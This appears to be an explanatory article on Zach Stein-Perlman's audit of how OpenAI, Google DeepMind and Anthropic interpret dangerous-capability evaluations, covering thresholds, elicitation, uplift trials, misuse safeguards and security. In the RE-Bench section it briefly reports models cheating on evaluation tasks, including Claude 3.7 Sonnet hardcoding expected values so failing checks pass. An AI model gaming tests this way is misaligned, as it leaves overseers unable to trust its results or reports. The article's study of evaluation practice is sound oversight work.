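# AI Safety Claims: Zach Stein-Perlman's audit of frontier AI companies' published safety claims

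## The project and the argument it checks

AI Safety Claims is a website that Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI governance, launched in 2025 to check companies' claims that their tests show a new AI model to be safe. The leading developers test their models for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, publish some of the results, and draw a conclusion from them. Stein-Perlman read what they published and judged that the results for 2025 models mostly do not support the companies' conclusions.

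Tests of this sort are called dangerous-capability evaluations. They might measure whether a model can solve problems that arise in growing a virus, break into a practice computer network, or carry out AI research without help. The company publishes the results in a model report, the document it issues with a new model. Some companies call this a system card or model card. A company's safety framework is a written policy that sets out which abilities require which protections. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger protections.

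Companies began to publish these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more later made the same promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve that had followed through. In 2025 there was still no widely used standard for what a model report should disclose about its tests, so each company chose how much to explain.

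### From scorecard to audit

Stein-Perlman studied companies' safety promises before he studied their tests. He co-authored *AI Safety Policies* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023), which checked six leading companies against 42 practices recommended by the UK government and found that the companies fell short. On 30 April 2024 he launched AI Lab Watch, a site that listed what companies could do to reduce extreme risks and scored them on it. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He told a commenter that he had originally wanted it to attract public attention but had realized some weeks earlier that it was not on track to do so. He launched it anyway, largely to learn from the response whether to continue.

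In September 2024 Stein-Perlman compared how the companies ran their dangerous-capability evaluations. He ranked Google DeepMind first, OpenAI level with Anthropic or slightly ahead of it, Meta far behind, and everyone else further back, though he endorsed this order only weakly. The comparison was mostly about procedure: whether a company covered the main threats, published its methods, drew out its model's full capabilities and let outsiders test it. He had not determined which tests were good, and he conceded that this might matter more than everything he had covered. He was annoyed that companies kept releasing results and nobody checked them.

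In late May 2025, Stein-Perlman released a public beta of AI Safety Claims, then called AI Safety Claims Analysis. He announced it alongside a rebuilt AI Lab Watch in his newsletter *I made a new safety scorecard*. As far as he knew, AI Safety Claims Analysis was "approximately the only analysis" of companies' tests for dangerous capabilities.

As of 13 July, Anthropic scored 27% on the rebuilt scorecard in AI Lab Watch (2025), Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%, while Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek each scored 5% or less. Stein-Perlman was uneasy about these figures, and wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. One reader asked him what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, a question much like the one he was asking the companies about their test scores.

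On 9 June 2025 Stein-Perlman published the project's main essay, in which he argued that the model reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly fail to support the companies' conclusions. In July he added a page on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. In the accompanying post, *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), he described the site as mostly a reference work for AI safety professionals. On 27 August, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), he introduced a small new scorecard on AI Safety Claims and warned that parts of the site did not yet cover GPT-5 or recent news from xAI.

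Stein-Perlman posted a notice on the front page of AI Lab Watch saying that he was no longer maintaining it as of September 2025 and that he might return or hand it to someone else. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists no issue of *AI Lab Watch* after that month. On his later forum profile, he lists his work as "researching donation opportunities" and describes AI Lab Watch as a past project. The notice does not mention AI Safety Claims, but his August warning about missing material is his last known comment on its condition.

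### The companies' argument

Until May 2025 the companies that published such results defended their models in one way: the model does not have the dangerous ability. They seldom wrote the reasoning out. Reconstructed, it runs like this:

1. The tests cover the dangerous ability, so that a model which could do the harmful thing in the world would also do well on them.
2. The score shows the model's best performance, or something near it.
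3. That score lies below the level that matters.
4. Therefore the model lacks the ability, and the company does not yet need the stronger protections that its safety framework would require.

A test can achieve coverage without reproducing the making of a weapon. It can be much easier than that, provided every dangerous model would pass it, because a model that fails is then safe in that respect. Stein-Perlman accepts this, and in 2024 he defended easy tests as a cheap early alarm. But a model that passes an easy test may or may not be dangerous, so the company needs other evidence. When he objects to a high score on a biology quiz, his point is that the quiz can no longer rule out danger, and he need not believe that the score proves the model is dangerous.

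The score must show the model's best performance, which depends on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompting, number of attempts and other effort that testers use to get the most out of a model. Suppose a model solves a hacking problem on one try in ten. Testers who allow one attempt will usually record a failure. With ten independent attempts, the model has about a 65% chance of solving the problem at least once, and a real attacker can keep trying. Testers may also withhold tools that an attacker would supply, or leave in place a formatting error that an attacker would fix in minutes. A score from a weak setup can therefore understate the model's ability, so it does not establish the upper limit that a safety argument needs.

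Suppose a company reports that its model answered 62% of the questions on a test of virology laboratory problems. It concludes that the model could not meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, but doesn't say what score would indicate danger. The result is reassuring if the danger begins at 80%, but alarming if it begins at 50%. Without knowing that level, a reader who accepts the 62% has no more reason to accept the conclusion than to reject it.

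A human baseline, the score of people on the same test, would help somewhat. If expert virologists average 55%, the model has outscored them, which is some reason for concern. The comparison is not conclusive, because the main worry in this example is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. The company may believe, perhaps correctly, that a novice with an expert adviser would still fail in the lab, but it would have to give that reason and name a result that would change its mind. Otherwise, when the next model scores 74% and the company draws the same conclusion, outsiders can't tell whether 74% was always acceptable or the company has raised its threshold.

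A stated threshold isn't enough by itself either. If the company sets the threshold at 70%, and better tools and repeated attempts would add ten points, the model that scored 62% could reach 72%. The company needs *s* + *g* < *T*, where *s* is the reported score, *g* is the number of points that better elicitation would add, and *T* is the threshold. If it publishes only *s*, readers have to guess *g* and *T*.

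From May 2025, some companies began to argue that their systems were safe because of safeguards, the measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, rather than just because the systems lacked dangerous abilities. Anthropic was first. OpenAI followed in July, as Stein-Perlman noted in *ChatGPT Agent*, and Google DeepMind and xAI had taken the same position on biology by late August. Stein-Perlman calls such safeguards load-bearing because the conclusion that the model is safe depends on them. For biological weapons, the argument is that filters and refusals stop extremists from misusing the model through the company's own service, and that security stops them from stealing the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. A thief with the weights could run the model without any filter. A company that argues this way no longer has to show that its model is weak,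 but it does have to show that its protections work, and he widened his audit to cover that too.

### How he reads a report, and how far that reaches

Stein-Perlman took the latest model report from each company and looked for the claim the company makes about each danger. For Anthropic's part of the first version, he used the Claude 3.7 Sonnet report because Claude 4 had just appeared. He then asked which results support each claim, since companies often publish a dozen scores without saying which would have changed their conclusion. For the results that seemed to matter, he looked for the threshold, human scores, and the result that would have led the company to the opposite conclusion. Last, he looked for signs of how well the company had elicited the model's capabilities, and compared its scores with other groups' where he could.

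Stein-Perlman wanted the companies to report their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds, which he thought "should be easy". Better elicitation, and some outside check that a company had run its tests properly, would take more effort.

The project audits the companies' reasoning, and a conclusion can be true even if the published reasons for it are bad. For example, Stein-Perlman thought Meta's cyber tests were worthless as evidence, but he did not think its model was dangerous. He also acknowledges that companies may have justifications they haven't shared for some practices that look dubious from outside.

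The public record also limits Stein-Perlman in another way. In 2024 he wrote that Anthropic let its models reason step by step during tests, based partly on conversations with its staff. The company later disclosed that some of its tests had not used this basic technique. In October 2024 he also withdrew a criticism of Anthropic after deciding that its policy was ambiguous and did not contain the commitment he had read into it. Security is even harder to judge from outside. When a commenter on his launch post said that Google protects its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic, he agreed, but said he could not find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture the difference.

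Stein-Perlman worked alone and labelled his site a beta. He calls his examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked" because the companies publish too little for a systematic survey. The examples are good evidence that a given score was too low or that a given argument is flawed, but nobody can use them to calculate how often companies underestimate their models, or by how much on average. His complaint about missing thresholds is better supported, since anyone can check the same report.

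### Whether such an audit matters

Stein-Perlman explained why he did the work in a comment under the June essay that takes up the question "So what?". Dangerous-capability evaluations are a crucial part of how companies prepare for models that might be very dangerous. He had noticed that the companies ran and interpreted them poorly, were misleading about it and were not improving. Some experts knew this, but nobody had written it up. Yet he began the same comment with "I don't know" and went on to wonder whether the evaluations matter at all. The usual case for them is that they warn a company in time for it to respond. He did not expect the results to much affect companies' safeguards or their decisions to train and release models, and he could not really see them informing governments either.

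Events that summer slightly weakened the case for his doubt. By August, four companies had said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities and that they had added protections in response. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the test scores influenced those decisions.

A more hostile objection came in July 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Stein-Perlman had posted a short complaint that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had released Grok 4 without testing it for dangerous capabilities. A critic replied that he was looking in the wrong place. The critic argued that safety frameworks don't commit any company to stop if the risks grow too high, and that many frameworks and test results are "active propaganda", written to confuse people about the danger. On this view, a company that publishes nothing might do less harm than one that publishes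 something misleading, and people could learn more about a company from what it asks of lawmakers and how openly its leaders speak about catastrophe. The critic conceded that keeping promises matters, that a few frameworks and tests have "real teeth", and that frameworks can help to make the risks common knowledge.

Stein-Perlman shared some of this pessimism, but he thought a company affects the danger mostly through how well it prepares for dangerous models, and much less through its influence on regulation. He therefore found sloppy reports informative, even though he was not worried about the models then on sale. If a company misreads its own tests while the stakes are low, he argued, that is a bad sign for whether it will notice a serious warning later and be honest when honesty makes it look bad.

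Stein-Perlman identified a larger disagreement as the crux. The critic held that nothing an AI company is likely to do could make it safe to build systems much smarter than people, so the only useful thing is to help prevent such systems from being built. Anyone who believes that has little use for grading companies' preparations. Stein-Perlman thought preparation could still change the outcome. The audit's value as a forecast depends on whether candor about small risks predicts candor about large ones, which is a plausible guess about how organizations behave, but neither of them offered evidence for it. The audit also has a use that requires no forecast. If some reports do mislead their readers, as the charge of propaganda implies, somebody has to go through them and show where.

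The claim that the frameworks are powerless has also weakened. At the end of September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. The Information reported that week that xAI had broken its new policy by releasing the model Grok Code Fast 1, a violation that AI Lab Watch had pointed out. By then Stein-Perlman had also taken up the critic's preferred subject, companies' policy advocacy. In the last newsletter issue that Reletter lists, he wrote that every leading US developer opposed strong regulations to some degree, but that they disagreed about weaker ones.

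## What the companies' reports claimed and left unexplained

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, focused on biology and hacking. He thought the models' scores in these areas often looked strong and that the companies seldom explained why the scores were reassuring. The companies' own reports mostly support his criticisms, but he overstated one of OpenAI's biology results and did not mention a weakness in Anthropic's case that is as serious as those he listed.

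### OpenAI

OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025. In their system card, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Being able to give that help would have put them at High, the level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger protections. OpenAI concluded that they had not reached that level.

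OpenAI based this on four sets of questions, which it also gave to versions of the models that it had trained not to refuse:

- **Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat.** OpenAI conceded that "this evaluation is reaching saturation", meaning that models now do too well for the test to be informative.
- **350 virology troubleshooting questions.** Every model beat the human average of 40%, including the older GPT-4o.
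- **Questions on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up only by doing the work.** o3 beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but no model beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.
- **108 questions on repairing faulty laboratory protocols.** Nineteen scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%. One version of o3 beat the median, and none reached the consensus.

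Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI's models matched or substantially outperformed the experts on the last three. This is true for virology, and for tacit knowledge if the models are compared with individual experts. On the protocol questions, it is true only of the version that could browse the internet and did not refuse, but that version matters most for a safety argument because it performed best. Its score may be inflated, because OpenAI adapted the questions from a published dataset and warned that online discussion of them could have affected the scores.

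His larger complaint, which does not depend on that result, is that OpenAI never stated what score would have counted as High. He also objects that all four tests measure what the model knows rather than what a novice can do with it, even though the threshold concerns novices. A July 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists Anthropic as the only one of seven companies to have run a trial comparing people who used the model with people who did not.

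One of OpenAI's two reasons for its conclusion on hacking was that its models did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. With twelve attempts at each challenge, o3 solved 59%. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, had scored 70% without internet access. OpenAI wrote that it compares these scores with thresholds under its framework, but it did not say what the thresholds are, so outsiders cannot tell how far 70% is from the level OpenAI would consider dangerous.

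OpenAI's other reason was better. OpenAI built two practice networks, one modeled on a small online retailer and one deliberately easier. No model could break through either network alone or with hints, and o3 and o4-mini succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code. Failure on the easier network is evidence of weakness, but o4-mini came close there, reaching every milestone OpenAI tracked and failing only at the final step.

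### Google DeepMind

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model report, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke the company's public commitments. Stein-Perlman worked from the report that followed, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which Google concluded that the model did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" toward chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

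The only scores Google published on this danger came from six multiple-choice tests, and it gave no human scores for comparison. Google reasoned that the knowledge tested is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a model that cannot answer the questions is less likely to be dangerous. This argument works only if the scores are low. Google wrote in its fuller technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), that the new model had outscored all its predecessors on every test.

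The conclusion therefore depended on a second kind of test, in which specialists graded the model's answers to open-ended questions. They found some answers "technically precise and potentially actionable", but the model did not get through all the key steps. Google published no figures from this test. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether Google believed the model was weaker than a human expert, that it was safe even if it was stronger, or both. Google has good reason to keep the bottlenecks secret, but it could have reported how often the specialists judged an answer usable.

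He was less critical about hacking, conceding that the reported results were low enough to suggest that the model lacked dangerous abilities. The model had solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges on a new benchmark, which Google set at the level of an experienced professional. That was enough to reach Google's alert threshold, which is set well below the critical level to give early warning. Google did not say where either threshold lay. It defined the critical level as help that cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, but did not explain how the number of solved challenges relates to that reduction.

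A June version of the model solved 6 of the 12, and Google again found it below the critical level. In May Google had written that the model struggled with "most" of the hard challenges, and now it wrote "many". Readers still could not tell whether solving eight would put the model at the critical level. Google disclosed only in the later report that it had given the model 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge on this benchmark and counted a single success as a solution, so a low score here is unlikely to be due to too few attempts.

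### Anthropic

Anthropic reached different conclusions about two models it released together in May 2025. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of these kinds, so it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution. Epoch AI, a research group, judged that decision largely justified. Anthropic concluded that the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" and released it under the weaker ASL-2 standard.

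Stein-Perlman wanted to know how Anthropic had concluded that Sonnet 4 was safe. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that it was safe. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic gave more thresholds than OpenAI or Google had, but it mostly left unclear what those thresholds meant and which tests its conclusion was based on.

| Biology test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
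|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology tasks (two) | Danger ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four parts | Reached on three | Approaching it |

The planning trial was a direct attempt to measure uplift. Groups of eight to ten hired participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divided the assisted scores by the control score to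 get the multiples in the table. Every participant's plan had at least one critical failure.

Stein-Perlman called the threshold for this trial "absurd" but gave no reason in the essay, referring readers to his website. One problem is that no model could have reached 5× uplift, even if everyone who used it had written a perfect plan. The largest possible uplift is 1/*c*, where *c* is the control group's score, so a control score of 25% limits uplift to 4×. Anthropic's alternative danger line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points.

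The 2.8× line was reachable, at a score of 70%, but with such small groups that score depends heavily on who is in the control group. If the control group had averaged 20%, the same result for Opus 4 would have been 3.15×, over the line. Sonnet 4 was further from the line, and the control average would have had to fall to 15% for it to cross. But Anthropic ran the trial on an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the one it released. Anthropic declined to clear Opus 4 even though its result was within the acceptable range, because it was "sufficiently close" to the limit. That was cautious, but it leaves readers unsure where the real limit was.

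Stein-Perlman called the threshold for the knowledge questions absurd too. Both models did better than the experts on 17 of 33 questions, which suggests that they already knew roughly as much as the experts. Anthropic would have become concerned only when a model matched or beat the experts on more than 80% of the questions. It feared that a model could give a novice the help an expert would, and it is hard to see why the model would need to be so much better than an expert to do that. The identical scores also can't explain why Anthropic cleared one model and not the other.

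Stein-Perlman's essay does not mention a weakness in how Anthropic interpreted the long virology tasks. Under Anthropic's own scheme, a model needs a score below 50% to be cleared, and a score between 50% and 80% calls for further evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored in that range on both tasks, but Anthropic noted only that it was below the 80% level at which danger is ruled in. The planning trial and the expert interviews, in which Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor, may have served as the further evaluation, but Anthropic did not say so.

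LAB-Bench is a public multiple-choice test of biological research skills. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic called its version of the test saturated and wrote that it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". For Claude 4, Anthropic used the test again and reported that the models were below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier judgment. Opus 4 had reached human level on protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, and stayed below the threshold only because it was poor at interpreting figures. Stein-Perlman allowed that some such changes might be justified, but the companies hadn't given their reasons.

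Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results because it considered them sensitive, though it shared the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. One reader of the essay defended high thresholds in general, arguing that models look more useful on the tests than they are in practice because the tests require little long-term memory or continuous learning. But even this reader could not understand how Anthropic had found one Claude 4 model potentially dangerous and the other safe.

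Anthropic's framework sets no formal threshold for hacking. The company concluded that its models did not have catastrophically risky hacking abilities and named two sets of tests as its key indicators. In the first, Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none. The second, which Anthropic considered its most realistic test, used three practice networks of 25 to 50 machines each. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed two of them, so Opus 4's score must have been high, but Anthropic didn't publish it. The company did not test Sonnet 4 on these networks.

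### Companies that published no results

Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber dangers, and Amazon said it had done a little adversarial testing of its Nova models, but neither published the results. When the site launched, xAI had reported no dangerous-capability tests, though it said it planned to run some. In February 2025 it promised an updated safety policy within three months, but missed the deadline. The companies that disclosed the most gave Stein-Perlman the most to criticize, so the number of his complaints would be a poor guide to which company was most careful.

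### When safeguards became the argument

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and announced that the system might be able to give novices meaningful help creating biological threats. It scored about as well on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as o3, which OpenAI had cleared in April. Because OpenAI had never stated a threshold, outsiders could not tell whether it had changed its conclusion because of new evidence or because it had become more cautious.

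OpenAI now relied on training the model to refuse dangerous requests and on a monitor to block harmful answers. It also promised to fix weaknesses quickly and ban offending users. It reported that the training prevented bad outputs for 88% of the inputs in one test set and 97% in another, and gave a figure of 84% for the monitor on a third set. If the two layers failed independently, about 2% of dangerous requests would get past both (0.12 × 0.16, using the lower training figure). But OpenAI measured the layers on different inputs, and a request that gets past the model's training may be more likely than most to get past the monitor, so the true share could be several times higher.

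Stein-Perlman judged these protections moderately robust and expected sophisticated users to be better at bypassing them than the test figures implied. He thought the weakest part of OpenAI's case was its assumption that users could not repeatedly defeat the protections, and he doubted that bans would be effective. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had found vulnerabilities. After OpenAI fixed them, nobody had a measure of how hard the next one would be to find. He called OpenAI's single paragraph on security vacuous and could not tell whether the company was claiming to meet its own standard. Overall, he considered OpenAI's work on ChatGPT Agent similar in quality to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's work, and better than that of all other AI companies.

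By late August, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also relied on safeguards. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman compared the four companies' evidence that people could not misuse their models through the companies' own services. He ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Both had outlined a reasonable plan centered on classifiers, which are programs that detect and block harmful output. Both had also given decent evidence that the plan worked, though neither had made a complete case. Anthropic also listed access controls, after-the-fact monitoring of use, and rewards for people who report flaws.

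The other two companies gave Stein-Perlman much less to assess. Google DeepMind used classifiers for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but did not say whether, or how well, they blocked harmful answers. xAI said it had deployed "filters" but did not explain what it meant by the word. It also claimed that even without them, its model answered no more than 1% of harmful requests. Stein-Perlman doubted this because the model did not refuse direct requests about a chemical weapon, though he acknowledged that xAI might have made its safeguards narrow on purpose.

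Stein-Perlman had stronger doubts about security. He judged the companies on a scale of security levels from SL1 to SL5, and thought current models needed SL3 because criminals might steal the weights and spread them widely. He found Google DeepMind's claim of SL2 "totally credible" but thought that level inadequate. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk without naming the attackers it could withstand, and he guessed its security was slightly above SL2. xAI claimed its security would stop a motivated thief without government backing. He thought this very implausible, since few technology companies are that secure and even Google does not claim to be.

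Anthropic claimed to be protected against organized criminals and corporate spies, which Stein-Perlman would have considered adequate if true. But its standard excluded insiders who have, or can request, "access to systems that process model weights". He thought this probably covered many employees, and that a company vulnerable to many of its own employees is also vulnerable to outsiders who can compromise one of them. Anthropic added the exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. He presumed it could not have met the old version, though he had no direct evidence of the motive.

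Under the essay's scorecard, Stein-Perlman wrote that security and misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend) matter more than misuse and are much harder to deal with. Only Anthropic said it eventually wanted to protect its weights from governments, and he did not think it was on track to do so in time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each said in their frameworks that they might weaken their protections if competitors did not adopt comparable ones. xAI had no such clause, but it had also published no plans for future security.

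## What other test results showed about the companies' scores

Other researchers reran some of the companies' tests, or used similar ones, and sometimes got much higher scores. Google also raised one of its own scores almost fivefold by recalculating it. These comparisons help show how close a published score is to a model's best performance.

Besides choosing the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, testers can read transcripts of failed runs and fix trivial faults, or fine-tune the model by training it further on similar tasks. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's 2024 comparison argued that fine-tuning is essential in tests for dangerous capabilities, because companies often let customers do it and anyone who stole the weights could too. Stein-Perlman accepted weak elicitation if the company leaves a wide enough safety margin, but he warned that the gap between decent and excellent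 elicitation can be large and unpredictable. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) listed adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind such tests, and judged that developers can't yet justify many of those assumptions well.

### Tools and room to reason

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In its buffer-overflow tests, a model must find an input that overruns a program's memory and makes the program print a score that is impossible in normal use. Meta gave each model the source code but let it reply only with the answer, so the model could not reason in writing or test an idea. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that they had "a ways to go" on the benchmark and were unlikely to disrupt hacking or the defense against it.

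Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this setup was unrealistically difficult. They built a system called Naptime, which lets a model browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. The model gets up to 16 steps per attempt, and Naptime automatically checks whether the attempt worked. They also reran Meta's original prompt for comparison. The scores below are averages on the buffer-overflow tests, where 1 is perfect.

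| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Stein-Perlman cited a rise from 5% to 100% on one set of these tests, which was GPT-4 Turbo's improvement from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00 with ten Naptime attempts. Tools and reasoning accounted for most of the gain, since a single Naptime attempt did far better than twenty attempts with Meta's prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited from the tools, so readers cannot correct a published score by adding a fixed amount for better elicitation. Glazunov and Brand also raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over twenty attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 by adding one sentence to the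 prompt that told it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

In another group of tests, the model had to provide an input that would crash a program, and GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76. Only part of the gain came from better elicitation. Glazunov and Brand had also added software that detects crashes more consistently, which by itself doubled the single-attempt score to 0.32. Some of the programs also had an unintended weakness that made them easy to crash, and once the researchers removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell to 0.55.

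Glazunov and Brand retested none of Meta's models, because they included only models that had proved good at using tools. No Meta model therefore made the jump from 5% to 100%, though Stein-Perlman's summary could suggest that one did. Glazunov and Brand's results refute what Meta wrote about language models' performance on the benchmark, but they don't show how much Meta's models would have gained. Stein-Perlman added that in CyberSecEval 3 Meta acknowledged the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation, yet kept the same method.

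### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 10% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). With a 1% rate, it is about 10%.

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily to a much higher one. Its later report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet used several different rules. For hacking challenges, one success in 5 to 30 attempts counted as a pass. For a set of 42 software problems, Anthropic averaged single attempts and set the threshold at 50%, and the model scored 23%. For a task that involved removing near-duplicate entries from a file, the threshold was a 20% success rate, and the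 model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials. At that rate, it would have had about a 76% chance of passing under the old ten-try rule.

Readers can't do the same calculation for the software problems, because an average doesn't show how the successes are distributed. If the model had a 23% chance of solving each problem on each try, it would solve about 93% of them within ten tries. If it always solved the same ten problems and never solved the others, more tries wouldn't raise its score. Anthropic would have to publish the results for each problem for readers to know how much extra tries would help.

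Stein-Perlman thought it was unreasonable to count only single attempts on the software problems. He also said that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed, and that he could not yet explain that person's view in terms the person would accept. One possible defense is that the threshold was whether a model could "reliably" do most tasks that take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours, and a model that fails nine times in ten is not reliable. But counting repeated attempts seems better for a test meant to rule out danger, because users can often run a model several times and keep the version that works, and because, as Anthropic originally argued, an occasional success may soon become a frequent one.

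Anthropic did use repeated attempts when it reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's general abilities. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists Anthropic's own figures for Claude on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Claude scored 78.2% with a single attempt and 84.8% when Anthropic generated several answers and used an internal scoring method to choose among them.

### RE-Bench and the best of several scores

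RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that METR designed to take a human expert several hours each. Models are scored on a scale where 0 means doing no better than the poor solution they start with, 1 means matching an expert's reference solution, and scores above 1 mean beating it.

The formula for the chance of at least one success does not apply to graded scores, so testers have to choose between reporting the average score and the best one. If three runs score 0, 0.1 and 0.8, the average is 0.3 and the best is 0.8. The choice matters more when scores vary widely between runs. Testers using METR's method give a model 32 hours in total, for example as sixteen two-hour runs, and generally count the best run.

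Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In May 2025, Google recalculated the same model's score using METR's method and published 0.73. Google still put the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance in the text of the updated card, and still cited its "poor median performance" as a reason to think it could not greatly speed up AI research.

In May Google said the model was below its alert threshold because it was "still far from matching human performance" on RE-Bench. That reason no longer held in June, when Google wrote that the model's best runs had scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions. Google kept its conclusion but gave a different, reasonable argument for it. It disclosed that it had set the threshold above human performance because RE-Bench's short, self-contained tasks should be especially easy for AI.

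Anthropic ran four of the seven tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24, and its predecessor, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, scored 0.21. Anthropic considered the improvement "within the noise". METR had earlier scored the predecessor at 0.51 on the same four tasks. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, and ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic found between the two models.

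Anthropic warned that infrastructure differences made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse and criticized the company for not discussing METR's result. But he acknowledged that METR's way of reporting scores seemed complicated and that he had not investigated it. This is an important gap in his argument, given what happened when Google changed its scoring. Anthropic reported an average. If METR's 0.51 counted the best of several runs, much of the difference could come from the scoring, and Anthropic's testers may have elicited about the same performance from the model as METR did. Even then, Anthropic's 0.24 would understate what a user could get by running the model several times.

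Counting only the best run can also make a model look too strong, because the top score may come from cheating. In June 2025 METR described models that cheated on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the expected values directly into its code so that failing checks would pass. Google looked at how its best RE-Bench runs had earned their scores and found no obvious cheating. Counting the best run also requires a way to tell which run is best. In one RE-Bench task the model cannot see its score, so Google used the average for that task.

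Newer models have since done better. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 97% success rate on a pass-or-fail version of the tasks in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, compiled from METR's published logs.

### Experts' scores in virology

For biology, outside testing supplied the human comparison that Google had left out. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and a Brazilian university, according to OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025). The test has 322 questions about practical lab problems, and 221 of them include an image. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the cause or the next step.

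According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists contributed more than 500 questions, drawing on their own lab experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and the team discarded those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. To get a human baseline, the team gave each virologist questions on the methods they claimed to know best. The virologists could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, and averaged 22.1%.

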